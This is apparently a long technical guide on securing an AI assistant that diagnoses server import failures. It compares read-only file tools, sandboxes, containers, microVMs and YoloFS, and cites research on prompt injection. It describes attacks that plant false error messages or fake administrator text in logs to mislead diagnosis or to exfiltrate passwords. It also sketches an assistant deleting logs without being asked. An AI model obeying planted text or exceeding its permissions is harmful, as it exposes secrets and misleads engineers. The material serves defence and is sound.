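*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models that had a shell as their only tool, and on average 19.6% of attacks succeeded. It then repeated 456 of the successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex, which have structured tools as well as a shell, and 102 of them (22.4%) worked again. The structured tools may not be why the others failed. Some would probably have failed on a second try in the original harness too, and some of the agents were also bad at their ordinary work in Claude Code and Codex. With GPT-4o-mini,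 they completed about a fifth of the tasks in Claude Code and fewer in Codex, and an agent that gets little done also carries out fewer attacks.

In a test on attacks chosen because they often worked, a warning in the prompt against following instructions found in files and tool results reduced the attacks' average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. The warning is very easy to add, but one model completed noticeably fewer of its tasks with it.

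Attackers who can keep trying need only a low success rate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition where 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, and no model withstood every attack. The participants could see the whole conversation, unlike a customer who types an attack into an address field.

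Some published attack success rates may be wrong. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) rescored one set of runs and found a success rate of 1.2%, compared with 21.7% under a cruder method. The cruder method counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even for a harmless purpose. Another fault dropped 91% of the attacks before they reached the agent, which would make an agent look safer than it is.

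### When the diagnosis is wrong

An attacker can still do harm through an engineer who acts on the assistant's answer. Suppose the attacker enters a convincing error message in a customer's address field, and the message ends up in a log. It blames a failure on the new version of the database and recommends going back to an old one. The assistant reads the log and repeats the recommendation, and the engineer installs the old version, which has a known security hole. This can happen even when all four limits work and the assistant reads only files in its allowed directories.

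Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, built an automated attack of this kind against agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. The attacker needs no account on the server, only access to a public web page or other interface that logs errors. The planted text suggests a plausible cause and remedy rather than giving an order, so an agent looking for a solution may adopt it. The researchers designed the remedy to look like a common fix so that the attack would also work when a person carries out the repair.

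*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) measured how often planted text changes the conclusions of a model that has no tools. GPT-4o-mini read synthetic security logs with text planted in 120 malicious entries per test. Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never got an attack classified as harmless. Text falsely attributed to an administrator succeeded for 68% of entries. When the model had to write a summary, text that imitated the end of the log and an official verdict succeeded for 96%, usually by making the model omit the attack or play it down.

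Restricting the model to prepared answers reduced that 96% to 38%. Separate readers on the import server would have the same weakness, since a planted line can make a reader choose the wrong `cause`. The experiment used one fairly old model, so newer models may do better. But explaining a failed import is much more like writing a summary than choosing a label.

People are more likely to believe a false diagnosis when it comes from an assistant that is usually right. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) raises this concern about systems that investigate break-ins, where an analyst may trust invented evidence because the tool's other findings have been sound.

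The best remedy is to keep outsiders' text out of the log. The import could log `record 4711: invalid postcode` and store the rejected record in a directory that the assistant can't read. Pasquini and colleagues propose a similar defence that cleans logs and other monitoring data before the agent sees them. In their tests, it blocked the attacks without making the agent worse at diagnosing faults, because diagnosis rarely depends on text from users. Such text matters more for an import, where the bad record may be the cause, but the engineer can open that record separately.

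If the log has to contain such text, the assistant should give a file and line number for every claim, and the harness should display those lines next to the answer. An engineer who sees that the database advice came from a customer's address field is unlikely to follow it. Before changing anything, the engineer should also check the diagnosis against something a customer can't write to, such as free disk space or the version number the database reports.

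The engineer can test this on the disposable copy of the server's directories. The log should contain a real error about a full disk and a rejected record with a false error about the database. The assistant should diagnose the failure several dozen times, because a model that is misled one time in twenty will usually pass a single test. The wording of the false error should vary, and some versions should look like ordinary log entries, since in Shah's tests disguised attacks often misled models that recognized obvious ones.

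## How sandboxing compares

Instead of building five file tools, an engineer could give the import assistant a sandboxed shell. The two designs stop harm at different points. Read-only tools limit the operations available to the model, so it can't delete a log if no tool deletes files. In a sandbox, the model can issue any command, but the program it starts fails when it tries to access anything outside the sandbox's limits.

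A sandbox doesn't have to recognize dangerous commands, so it avoids the trouble with `find` and `rm` that defeats command filters. But it has to withstand any program the model can write. The file tools don't have this problem because they never run the model's code, but they have to handle every path and option correctly.

### What enforces the limits

Landlock is part of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that handles every request to open a file or use the network. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, explains how a program uses it to restrict itself. The program chooses which kinds of action to restrict and lists the directories where each is still allowed, and the kernel refuses those actions everywhere else. Any program it then starts inherits the restrictions and cannot lift them. If a harness gives the shell only read access to `/srv/app/logs`, deletion fails there whether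 the model uses `rm` or a Python script.

Landlock's file rules only grant access. A rule for `/srv/app/config` also covers the `.env` file inside it, and no other rule can exclude that file. The engineer would have to list the permitted settings files one by one, or move the passwords out of the directory.

The available restrictions also depend on the kernel version. Salaün's sample code skips any restriction that an older kernel doesn't support, which protects most users as far as possible but can leave a gap that nobody notices. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that refuses to run on kernels older than 6.12 for this reason.

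Seatbelt, the macOS counterpart, is a set of rules that the kernel applies to a program and everything it starts. Bubblewrap, a Linux tool run as `bwrap`, instead builds a new view of the file system. According to Arch Linux's *bwrap*, the view starts empty, and whoever runs the command adds directories to it. These can be read-only, according to GNU Guix's *bubblewrap*. If the engineer adds only `/srv/app/logs` and `/srv/app/config`, then `/srv/app/logs-private` doesn't exist inside the sandbox.

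The bubblewrap project warns that its tool is not a ready-made sandbox. The level of protection is "entirely determined by the arguments passed to bubblewrap," so one wrong argument can make the whole server visible.

A container, such as one run with Docker, combines a separate view of the file system with limits on memory and processor time and a filter on requests to the kernel. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) explain in *Firecracker* that a filter allowing fewer kinds of request protects the kernel better but breaks more software. A trivial Linux program makes 15 kinds of request, but a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224 to run without problems.

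All of these designs share the host's kernel. A program that exploits a kernel bug can take over the entire server, including every file the sandbox was supposed to hide.

A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel. Programs inside send their requests to that kernel, and a monitor program on the host provides a few simulated devices, such as a disk. An attacker who takes over the inner kernel still has to break through the monitor or the hardware isolation. Agache and colleagues kept their monitor, Firecracker, to about 50,000 lines of code so that there would be fewer places to break through. QEMU, a general-purpose alternative, has over 1.4 million lines.

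The stronger separation adds less overhead than it used to. Ordinary virtual machines take seconds to start, whereas Firecracker starts running a program in less than 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory. Wang and Zheng report that Bubblewrap starts in about 30 milliseconds and Docker without administrator rights in about 300. Such delays add up for a coding agent that runs dozens of commands a minute, each in a new sandbox. They hardly matter for the import assistant, which could keep one sandbox for the whole session.

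### A deletion and an upload

Suppose the assistant has a shell and the engineer starts it in `/srv/app`. The assistant finds that the disk was full and, without being asked, runs `rm` on the old logs. In another session, it reads the customer record with the planted instruction and tries to send the server's passwords to a web page.

With the five file tools, both attempts fail. The assistant can only report that the disk is full, and `read_file` blocks access to `.env`. Even if the assistant could read the file, it would have no tool for sending the contents anywhere.

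What operating-system rules block depends on who wrote them. Zed's *Sandboxing* documents the defaults in Zed, a code editor that sandboxes its built-in agent with Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux. Shell commands can write anywhere in the open project except to Git's own data, can read most of the file system, and can't use the network without approval. On the import server, `rm` would delete the logs. The upload would fail, but the assistant could still print the passwords, and the harness would send them to the model's provider. Rules written for this task, with read access to the two directories and no network, would stop the deletion too.

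A container protects the logs only if the engineer makes them read-only or gives the container a copy. Containers usually access the host's files through a mount, which shows the real directory inside the container. If the mount is writable, running `rm` in the container deletes the server's logs. The upload also works if `/srv/app/config` is mounted and the container has a network connection, which Docker provides by default.

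A microVM can lose the logs in the same way. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) presents a microVM sandbox for macOS that automatically shares the current directory with the agent, because developers expect it to be there. Prasakis acknowledges that the agent may read, edit or destroy anything in that directory. The separate kernel makes it much harder for the agent to reach the rest of the computer, but it doesn't protect the shared files.

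### Blocking the network

The simplest way to prevent uploads is to give the sandbox no network access. This works for the import assistant because only the harness has to contact the model's provider, and the harness can run outside the sandbox.

Coding agents often need to download packages, so their sandboxes allow connections to a list of hosts. Landlock can't enforce such a list by itself, because its network rules apply to ports, not hosts. Zed sends traffic through a proxy that checks the host, and programs that ignore the proxy settings may stop working. Wang and Zheng point out that a permitted address can also serve endpoints an attacker controls. If the list includes a site where anyone can open an account, an attacker can receive stolen data there. A sandbox can check the full web address of each request, but for encrypted connections the programs inside have to trust the sandbox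 to decrypt their traffic.

If the import assistant had to look up an error on a software vendor's website, the engineer could split the work between two sandboxes. One would read the logs without network access, and the other would have network access but receive only an error code from a fixed list. Wang and Zheng designed their sandbox to connect stages like these, each with its own limits.

Network limits are also easy to get wrong: in 2026, agents under test reached outside systems through flawed or misconfigured isolation.

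### When the sandbox doesn't fit the work

Zhong and colleagues attribute 41 of their 290 reports to sandbox misfit, meaning that a sandbox was too strict for legitimate work or too permissive to prevent harm. Sandboxes blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. A sandbox that is too strict is hard to loosen while it's running. Bubblewrap and Docker set which directories are visible at startup, and a process under Landlock can tighten its rules but not relax them.

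In the versions that Zhong and colleagues compared, Codex and Cursor ran commands in a sandbox by default. If a command failed there, they asked the user to approve running it without the sandbox. Someone who wants a build to finish has a reason to agree, and repeated requests led some users to disable the sandbox entirely. Users had to turn the sandbox on themselves in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot, and OpenCode had none.

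If Bubblewrap is missing on Linux or can't create a sandbox, Zed may also run the command without a sandbox and without asking the user. It adds a warning to the tool's output, but an engineer might overlook it.

The overly permissive sandboxes let agents delete files in a writable project or leak credentials that the user had shared with them. An import assistant could leak credentials in the same way if its sandbox included `/srv/app/config/.env`.

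Many agent users don't have a sandbox. Prasakis surveyed 68 agent users and found that 26 (38.2%) were using a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never used one. Most of the 35 said they had never considered it. Those who had tried one commonly complained about setting up tools and logins again, getting the network to work, and sharing files with the host. Prasakis calls the survey informal. A third of the respondents worked in security, so the share of ordinary users with a sandbox may well be lower.

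### What Zed does not guarantee

Zed's documentation acknowledges that the operating system or Zed's code may contain bugs, and that its sandbox enforces only the restrictions the user chose. If the user approves writing to the home directory, the sandbox won't stop the agent from adding an attacker's login key there. On Windows, where the sandbox runs inside a Linux layer, Zed can't guarantee the same protection for files on the Windows drive.

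The sandbox covers only the agent's shell and its tool for fetching web pages, so a file written inside it can still cause harm when something outside uses it. Zed gives the example of an agent that changes a project's build instructions. If the user later runs the build in an ordinary terminal, the agent's code runs there without restrictions.

On the import server, an assistant with a sandboxed shell that can write to `/srv/app` could change the import's settings. The import would use those settings the next night with its own permissions, after the sandbox had closed. With read-only access, the assistant can't create or change files that other programs use.

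Zed concludes that "a sandbox is not a substitute for good security practices" and recommends it as one layer among several.

### Holding back changes with YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS for agents that have to change files. It sits between the agent and the ordinary file system and holds back changes until the user accepts them. It keeps a map that links each changed path to a new copy, to an original file elsewhere on the disk, or to nothing. Edits go into a copy, and when the agent deletes a file, YoloFS marks the path as empty but leaves the original on the disk. Commands see the changed version, so a build works normally. The agent can't accept its own changes. At the end, the user reviews which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and then accepts or discards the changes.

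After each command, YoloFS also takes a snapshot and shows the agent what the command changed. If a code checker deletes two source files, the agent can see this and return to the previous snapshot. A journal keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can still find out what went wrong.

Snapshots can't undo a leak, so YoloFS can stop a read before it happens. For each path, the user can allow all access, allow only reading, refuse access, or have YoloFS ask before every access or only before writes. If opening a path requires approval, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the path and the operation. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses access.

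On the import server, `rm` would appear to work, but the real logs would stay where they were and the disk would stay full, which might confuse the assistant. The planted instruction is a harder case because YoloFS doesn't require approval for files inside the project by default, so the engineer would need a rule for `.env`. YoloFS also doesn't control the network, so the assistant could still upload customer records from `import.log`.

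The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on the eleven small projects in which a routine command secretly caused damage. The original files survived in all eleven. In eight, Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it without being told to look for it. In the other three, it took the damage for a normal part of the task. For example, one script replaced the project's settings and its `.env` file during an installation, and Claude Code judged the new contents safe. The user could still have rejected the changes, but only by noticing the problem during the review.

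Reviewing changes before committing them is easy in a small project. In a speed test that included building the Linux kernel, YoloFS had more than 100,000 files to commit at the end. Nobody will read a list that long, so a harmful change could easily get through.

A further test used 112 routine tasks, such as copying a file or searching a directory. An interaction here means that the agent couldn't continue until the user responded:

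| Agent | Tasks completed | Interactions per task | Inside the project | Outside the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

(The overall figures also include tasks that used symbolic links.)

YoloFS more than halved the interruptions in Claude Code without reducing its success rate. The reduction may be smaller in everyday use, because the researchers told every agent to use shell commands, and Claude Code doesn't need approval to read files inside the project with its own tools. Codex needed just as few interactions with an ordinary sandbox. But Codex's prompts showed a command, sometimes hundreds of characters long, whereas YoloFS's prompts showed the path that a program was trying to open. Because the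 test always allowed access, it measured how often people would have to decide but couldn't show whether they would decide better.

### The approaches side by side

The table compares the file tools with four ways of containing a shell:

| | Read-only tools | Operating-system rules | Container | MicroVM | YoloFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | no such operation | blocked outside writable directories | blocked outside writable mounts | blocked outside writable shared directories | held back until the user accepts it |
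| Reading secrets | refused outside the allowed directories | depends on the rules; some defaults allow most reads | limited to what the user mounts or passes in | limited to what the user shares or passes in | asks or refuses, depending on the path |
| Network exfiltration | no such operation | blocked if the rules cover the network | blocked if the container has no network | blocked if the machine has no network | not covered |
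| Resource exhaustion | output caps and timeouts | needs separate limits | limits on memory and processor time | fixed memory and processors | not covered |
| Code that has to be correct | the tools and their path checks | the kernel and the rules | the kernel and the container's settings | the monitor and the host's support for virtual machines | the YoloFS kernel module |
| Set-up effort | write and test five small tools | low if the harness includes a sandbox | build an image and choose mounts | build an image and choose shared directories | install a kernel module on Linux 6.8 or 7.0 |
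| Tasks supported | finding and reading files | shell work within the rules | most Linux software | most Linux software, including some that a container's filter blocks | most shell work, including changes to files |

Sandboxing has some advantages over read-only tools. An engineer who already uses containers could run a shell in one, mount the two directories read-only and turn off the network. This would prevent the deletion and the upload just as effectively as the file tools do, and the assistant could also count errors by hour or unpack an old log.

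File tools and a sandboxed shell differ in what happens when something fails. A mistake in a file tool usually exposes another file that the account can read. A shell lets the model write and run programs, so a planted instruction could lead it to attack the kernel, and a successful exploit would expose the whole server. That attack is much harder than persuading a model to run `curl`, and a microVM makes it harder still. A more likely failure is that someone adds a writable mount or restores the network for another job and forgets to undo it. The assistant could then immediately delete or upload files through the shell, whereas the file tools would still have no operation for either.

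### NVIDIA's controls

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published in January 2026, comes from the company's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them. The team considers three controls mandatory for coding agents and recommends six more. The last column shows how far the five file tools already meet them:

| Control | Status | With the file tools alone |
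|---|---|---|
| Block network access except to known-good places | mandatory | the tools have no network operation |
| Block writes outside the workspace | mandatory | the tools can't write |
| Block writes to the agent's configuration files | mandatory | the tools can't write |
| Prevent reads outside the workspace | recommended | the allowlist does this |
| Sandbox the whole development environment and everything it starts | recommended | no |
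| Separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's | recommended | no, but the model can't run its own code |
| Get approval every time an action would break the isolation | recommended | only in part: approval for an extra directory lasts for the session |
| Supply only the secrets a task needs, and keep them out of the agent's direct reach | recommended | yes, once the engineer has moved the password file |
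| Clear out or rebuild the sandbox regularly | recommended | the tools store nothing between sessions |

NVIDIA prioritizes restricting writes over restricting reads because a coding agent that can write outside its workspace can plant code that runs later without restrictions. For the import assistant, restricting reads matters more, since disclosure is the main harm it can still do. Applying only NVIDIA's mandatory controls to a shell would leave both `.env` and the confidential logs readable.

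NVIDIA argues that checks inside an application aren't enough, because the application can't see or control what another program does once it has started. This is a strong objection to command filters, but it applies much less to the file tools, which start only their own workers and possibly ripgrep with fixed options. A programming error could still make a tool do something its author never intended, and a sandbox would limit the damage. NVIDIA notes that many products sandbox only the shell, so their file and search tools run outside the sandbox. Its July 2026 follow-up, *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, still lists sandboxing and network restrictions among its main measures.

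### Running the file tools inside a sandbox

Read-only file tools and sandboxing work well together because they fail for different reasons. The file tools already run in a small MCP server under the `import-reader` account, so to sandbox them the engineer only has to change how that server starts. The harness stays outside the sandbox, where it can contact the model's provider, and exchanges requests and results with the server through standard input and output.

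This command starts the server with Bubblewrap:

```
bwrap --unshare-all --new-session --die-with-parent --clearenv \
      --ro-bind /usr /usr \
      --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
      --proc /proc --dev /dev \
      --ro-bind /opt/import-tools /opt/import-tools \
      --ro-bind /srv/app/logs /srv/app/logs \
      --ro-bind /srv/app/config /srv/app/config \
      --remount-ro / \
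      /usr/bin/python3 /opt/import-tools/server.py
```

Among other things, `--unshare-all` gives the server its own empty network, so it cannot connect to any other machine. `--new-session` prevents a program in the sandbox from typing into the terminal that started it. Programs could once do this in Flatpak, which installs Linux applications and uses Bubblewrap to isolate them. `--clearenv` removes environment variables, which often contain access tokens.

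Each `--ro-bind` makes one directory visible and read-only. The server needs `/usr` for Python and ripgrep, and `/proc` because `read_file` uses it to open a file it has already checked. `--remount-ro /` makes the rest of the new file system read-only. A few in-memory directories, such as `/dev/shm`, remain writable, but their contents disappear when the server stops.

If an update to the tools brought back the check that compares only the beginning of the path, it would accept `/srv/app/logs-private/april.log`, but that file doesn't exist inside the sandbox. The link from `/srv/app/logs/old` to `/srv/app/logs-private` wouldn't work either, because its target is also missing there. If a mistake let the model pass ripgrep an option that runs another program, that program could read the two directories but couldn't change them or contact a web page.

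The sandbox can't replace the checks inside the tools. A hard link in `/srv/app/logs` to a confidential log still opens, because the mount shows every file in the directory. If an administrator has mounted a backup disk there, its files open too. If `.env` has to stay in `/srv/app/config`, it is also visible, but `import-reader` can't read it if the engineer has denied that account permission.

A separate network also doesn't block Unix sockets, special files through which programs on the same computer communicate. Zed blocks these because some connect to services that can run commands outside the sandbox. The engineer should make sure neither directory contains a socket that `import-reader` can use.

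Bubblewrap doesn't limit memory or processor time. The engineer can set those limits by starting the server through systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux systems, with `MemoryMax` and `CPUQuota`. The kernel enforces both, even if a bug stops the tools from enforcing their own limits.

On Ubuntu 23.10 and later, Bubblewrap may also need a security profile before it can create a sandbox. According to Zed's documentation, Ubuntu has included one since version 25.04. If Bubblewrap fails for any reason, the server should not start. The engineer will notice and fix missing file tools, but might not notice a missing sandbox because the assistant would still appear to work.

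To test the sandbox separately from the tools, the engineer can replace the last line of the command with other programs. As with the test for writes, the account should be one that can normally do all of these things:

| Program | Expected result |
|---|---|
| `cat` on `/srv/app/logs/import.log` | contents |
| `cat` on `/srv/app/logs-private/april.log` | no such file |
| `cat` on `/srv/app/logs/old/april.log` | no such file |
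| `touch` on `/srv/app/logs/test` | read-only file system |
| `curl` on the numeric address of a server that normally answers | no connection |

The last test needs a numeric address because the sandbox doesn't contain the files for looking up names. A request to a named website would probably fail even if the network were open, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that the sandbox had blocked it.

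## What an agent loses without a shell, and when to give it one

With only the five file tools, the import assistant can find and show text, but it can't count, sort or unpack it, or run the import again. An engineer should consider these limits before ruling out a shell, because a well-configured sandbox can keep a shell from deleting the logs or uploading the passwords.

### The case for a shell

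Suppose the engineer asks whether the invalid postcodes are a new problem. The answer is spread over a month of logs, most of them compressed, and an assistant with a shell can get it in one call:

```
zgrep -h "invalid postcode" /srv/app/logs/import.log* \
  | cut -c1-10 | sort | uniq -c
```

`zgrep` searches both compressed and ordinary files, `cut` keeps the date at the start of each line, and the other two programs count how often each date occurs. The model gets about thirty short lines. If the import rejects 640 records a night, there would be about 19,200 matching log lines, or roughly 576,000 tokens at 120 characters per line. The file tools couldn't return them all, because `search_text` stops at 100 matches and can't open compressed files.

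The tools built into a harness cover a fixed set of operations, and Zhong and colleagues observe that agents rely on the shell for everything else. With a shell, the model can combine small programs to answer questions that nobody foresaw.

An assistant with a shell can also test a guess. If it suspects that a library update broke the import, it can run the import on a test copy with the library's old version. An assistant that can only read files has to infer the cause from what the log records.

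SWE-agent's special tools beat a plain shell in 2024, but its team has since built mini-SWE-agent, which uses only bash. According to the project's *Nano SWE Agent*, much of the earlier tooling became unnecessary as models improved. For example, the team would rather let the model work out the commands for proposing a change on GitHub than write a tool for it. Each command runs as an independent process, so a developer can move the agent into a container by changing the one call that starts commands.

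The mini-SWE-agent project reports a score of over 74% on SWE-bench Verified with Gemini 3 Pro, a model from November 2025. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that people checked for clear descriptions and correct tests. SWE-bench also uses mini-SWE-agent to compare models, since it gives them all the same minimal environment.

Scores on this benchmark are no longer a good measure of ability. OpenAI, which had helped to create it, published an audit in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. At least 59.4% of the 138 often-failed problems that OpenAI examined had tests that reject correct solutions. The 74% still shows that a shell is enough for a capable agent to repair real software. It doesn't show that other tools would add nothing,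 and a model that remembers a repair hardly needs tools to find it.

### Three tool sets compared

Yang, Yu and Desell compared tool sets directly, with the same models and prompts throughout. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each worked with three sets of tools:

- its normal tools, including a shell and an editor
- a shell and tools for reading and searching, without the editor
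- a single tool, `execute_code`, which runs Python and bash and remembers variables between calls

The agents did 93 computation tasks, such as processing data or solving numerical problems, and 100 repairs from SWE-bench. They attempted each task three times with each tool set. The table compares `execute_code` with whichever of the other two sets was cheaper:

| Tasks and agent | Difference in pass rate | Difference in cost |
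|---|---|---|
| Computation, Claude Code | 0.0 points | −24.6% |
| Computation, Codex | +2.5 points | −6.7%, not significant |
| Repairs, Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4%, not significant |
| Repairs, Codex | +0.3 points | −19.9% |

None of the differences in pass rate is statistically significant. On the repairs, Codex saved money partly by putting several commands into one script, which reduced its tool calls from 22.9 to 17.1 per run.

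Claude Code had to write a script for every edit, and its output grew by 40%. But most of the extra cost came from failed repairs. On problems it usually solved with all three tool sets, the difference was only 4.1%, which could be due to chance.

The study has some weaknesses. Codex has no switch for disabling its editor, so the researchers used the prompt to tell Codex not to edit with it, and Codex almost always complied. The researchers also wrote the computation tasks, which nobody else has validated.

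The study's main limitation for the import assistant is that all three tool sets could run code. Its results support choosing between a shell and a code tool based on cost, but it did not test an agent that can only read files, so it doesn't show how much pass rates might fall without code execution.

### What is known about agents that only read

Little published evidence compares a read-only agent with a shell agent on the same questions. One small comparison comes from Goyal (2026), in *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, published by Braintrust, a company that sells software for evaluating AI. Agents answered questions about a collection of GitHub issues, such as how many open ones mention security. One agent had tools for searching and reading files, another had a shell, and a third could query a database in SQL. These are the results of the first run:

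| Agent | Correct | Average tokens | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 100% | 155,531 | $0.51 | 45 seconds |
| Search and read tools | 63.0% | 1,275,871 | $3.89 | 126 seconds |
| Shell | 52.7% | 1,062,031 | $3.34 | 401 seconds |

The table is a poor guide to whether file tools or a shell work better, because the file tools' lead comes from a first run with serious faults. Some shell commands that should have taken milliseconds timed out after 10 seconds, and five of the expected answers were wrong or ambiguous. The shell was just-bash, an imitation that reimplements common commands. The gap narrowed considerably after repairs to the test and to just-bash. In the office-work tests in *Is Bash All You Need?*, the shell did better.

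The database's advantage is more believable because the questions involved counting and grouping, which a query language handled better than the shell agent's elaborate chains of commands. Goyal later gave an agent both a shell and the database. It checked its query results by searching the files and was the most reliable of all, but it used about twice as many tokens as the agent with only the database.

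Fault location in code gives a more favourable picture of reading. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, planted 610 single-line faults in short Python programs and asked agents to name the faulty line. They then rewrote the programs in five ways that left their behaviour unchanged, so that agents couldn't rely on remembering the originals. In one condition the agents had only a description of the task and the source code. In another they could run the program or step through it in a debugger, and the prompt told them to do so:

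| Model | Rewritten programs, reading only | Rewritten programs, running code |
|---|---|---|
| Luna 6 | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 97.9% | 99.2% |
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Running code removed about 60% of the remaining errors for the two weaker models, but it used 14.7 to 27.0 times as many tokens and cost 3.4 to 5.0 times as much. When the tools were optional, those models still got most of the improvement, usually by just running the program.

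Stronger models may have less need to execute code. In an earlier experiment that Daxerer and colleagues cite, access to such tools raised Qwen 3.6's repair rate on deliberately obscured programs from 78.0% to 94.8%, but raised GPT-5.4's only from 91.3% to 91.7%.

The original programs were mostly under twenty lines long. Rewriting made many of them several times longer, but the agents still saw all of the code at once. A failed import is harder to diagnose because the assistant has to find the relevant lines first, and the cause may be something that no file records, such as a database server that was briefly unreachable. Current models can probably reason from evidence in the text without running anything, but better reasoning won't make up for evidence that isn't there.

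Some developers already limit coding agents to read-only tools while the agents search for code. The agent in *Learning Adaptive Parallel Execution for Efficient Code Localization* (2026) finds the relevant code with three such tools, `grep`, `glob` and `read_file`. *SWE-Adept* (2026) gives only search tools to the agent that locates a fault. These tools first return a brief outline of the code, and the agent reads the full code once it has a list of candidates.

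### The least powerful tools for each task

An agent's work can involve inspecting files, calculating something from them, editing them or running programs. Each needs different tools:

| The task needs | Example on the import server | Least powerful tool set |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Why did last night's import stop? | the five file tools |
| Calculation | On which nights did rejections increase? | the file tools and a counting tool |
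| Varied calculation | Any question about patterns in the logs | an emulated shell over a read-only view |
| Editing | Correct a directory name in a settings file | the file tools and an editor for named files, with approval |
| A known program | Does the import accept record 4711? | a tool that runs one fixed test on a copy |
| Any program | Repair the import's code and test the repair | a shell in a sandbox |

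Letting an agent edit files may also let it choose which programs run. If a settings file names a program that the import starts, an agent that can edit the file can change what runs the next night. The editing tool for such a file should accept changes only to particular settings, such as the directory name, and the engineer should see the exact change before it takes effect.

A coding agent belongs in the last row, because no developer can list in advance every program that a project uses.

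### Adding a counting tool

A tool that groups similar messages would keep the 640 postcode errors from hiding the full disk. It removes the timestamp, replaces every number with `#` and counts the results:

```
def count_messages(lines, text):
    counts = Counter()
    for line in lines:
        if text in line:
            message = line[20:220]
            counts[re.sub("[0-9]+", "#", message)] += 1
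    return counts.most_common()
```

For last night's log, the model would get two lines:

```
640  ERROR record #: invalid postcode
  1  ERROR disk full on volume #
```

The disk error now stands out, and the result takes a few dozen tokens instead of about 19,000. If the tool shortens a long list, it should keep the rarest messages as well as the most common ones, because the error that stops a program often occurs only once. It should also limit how many different messages it holds in memory. Grouping works badly if the log quotes customers' text, because nearly every line is then different.

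A parameter could group the counts by day, which would answer the question about postcodes. The tool would also have to read compressed logs and limit their unpacked size, because a small compressed file can become very large when unpacked.

Some of the information an agent loses without a shell isn't stored in files. A tool called `disk_space` could take no arguments and return the free space on the disk that holds the logs. The model supplies no text to the tool, so a planted instruction can at worst make the assistant call it unnecessarily.

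### An emulated shell

Each new tool takes work to write and test, and the harness sends its definition to the model with every request. If the engineer keeps adding tools for sorting, comparing and extracting columns, an emulated shell may be simpler. It accepts ordinary command lines but runs its own versions of the commands inside one program, so a `grep` command doesn't start the server's real `grep`.

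just-bash, which Vercel offers for agents, includes about eighty commands, among them `grep`, `awk`, `sort`, `uniq` and `zcat`. Its `OverlayFs` option reads files from the real disk and keeps any changes in memory. Vercel's *In-Memory Implementation* recommends it for letting an agent explore code without trusting it not to break anything. For the import assistant, the engineer could make just the two directories visible and mark both as read-only:

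```
const fs = new MountableFs({ base: new InMemoryFs() });
for (const dir of ["/srv/app/logs", "/srv/app/config"]) {
  fs.mount(dir, new OverlayFs({ root: dir, readOnly: true }));
}
const bash = new Bash({ fs, cwd: "/srv/app/logs" });
```

The model can now count postcode errors by date with a command much like the one at the start of this section, using `zcat` and `grep` instead of `zgrep`. If it runs `rm` on a log, the real file isn't deleted. `curl` isn't available unless the developer configures network access, and Python and JavaScript are off by default. Like a sandbox, just-bash doesn't have to recognize dangerous commands.

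The engineer still has to supply several of the limits from earlier sections:

- `/srv/app/config/.env` is visible, unless the engineer has moved it or denied the account permission to read it.
- just-bash can limit the number of commands and loop iterations, but the harness has to cap the text that goes back to the model.
- Cancelling a script takes effect only between statements. A slow command can run on, so the server should run each call in a worker process that it can kill.

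An emulated shell also has much more code to trust than five small tools. just-bash runs without a virtual machine, and a bug in it could expose whatever its process can reach. Socket's *just-bash*, which lists version 3.0.2, shows that the project's developers still called it beta software in July 2026. gbash is a similar project at an even earlier stage, and its *Threat Model* recommends containers or virtual machines for production work with sensitive data. The import server's logs contain customer records, so an emulated shell there should run under the `import-reader` account and inside Bubblewrap, as the file tools do.

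### Requesting a test run

Sometimes a diagnosis depends on running something. The assistant may suspect that record 4711 makes the import crash, but the log ends too early to confirm it. It can then hand a written request to a separate runner:

```
{"action": "test_import",
 "batch": "2026-10-06",
 "record": 4711,
 "reason": "The log ends while this record is being processed"}
```

The harness checks that the action is on a fixed list and that the batch and record exist. It shows the reason to the engineer but doesn't pass it on. After the engineer approves, the runner imports that one record into an empty test database, in a sandbox without network access or production passwords. The assistant gets the result as ordinary untrusted text, subject to the usual output cap.

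If the action is fixed, the runner can be a short script. It needs a model only if it has to work out how to run the test, and then the request will probably contain free text. That text could carry an instruction planted in the log to an agent with a shell. The engineer should therefore start such an agent in a separate session and choose its sandbox as if an attacker had written the request. The agent should work on disposable copies of files and have no access to secrets.

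### Permission tiers

An organization with many agents may not want to decide all this for each one. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, proposes assigning every agent to one of five tiers:

| Tier | Intended for | File access | Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readonly` | exploring and reviewing | reading and searching | no |
| `scribe` | scanners and writers of documentation | also writing, in declared paths | no |
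| `operations` | Git, automated builds and deployment | reading and writing | yes |
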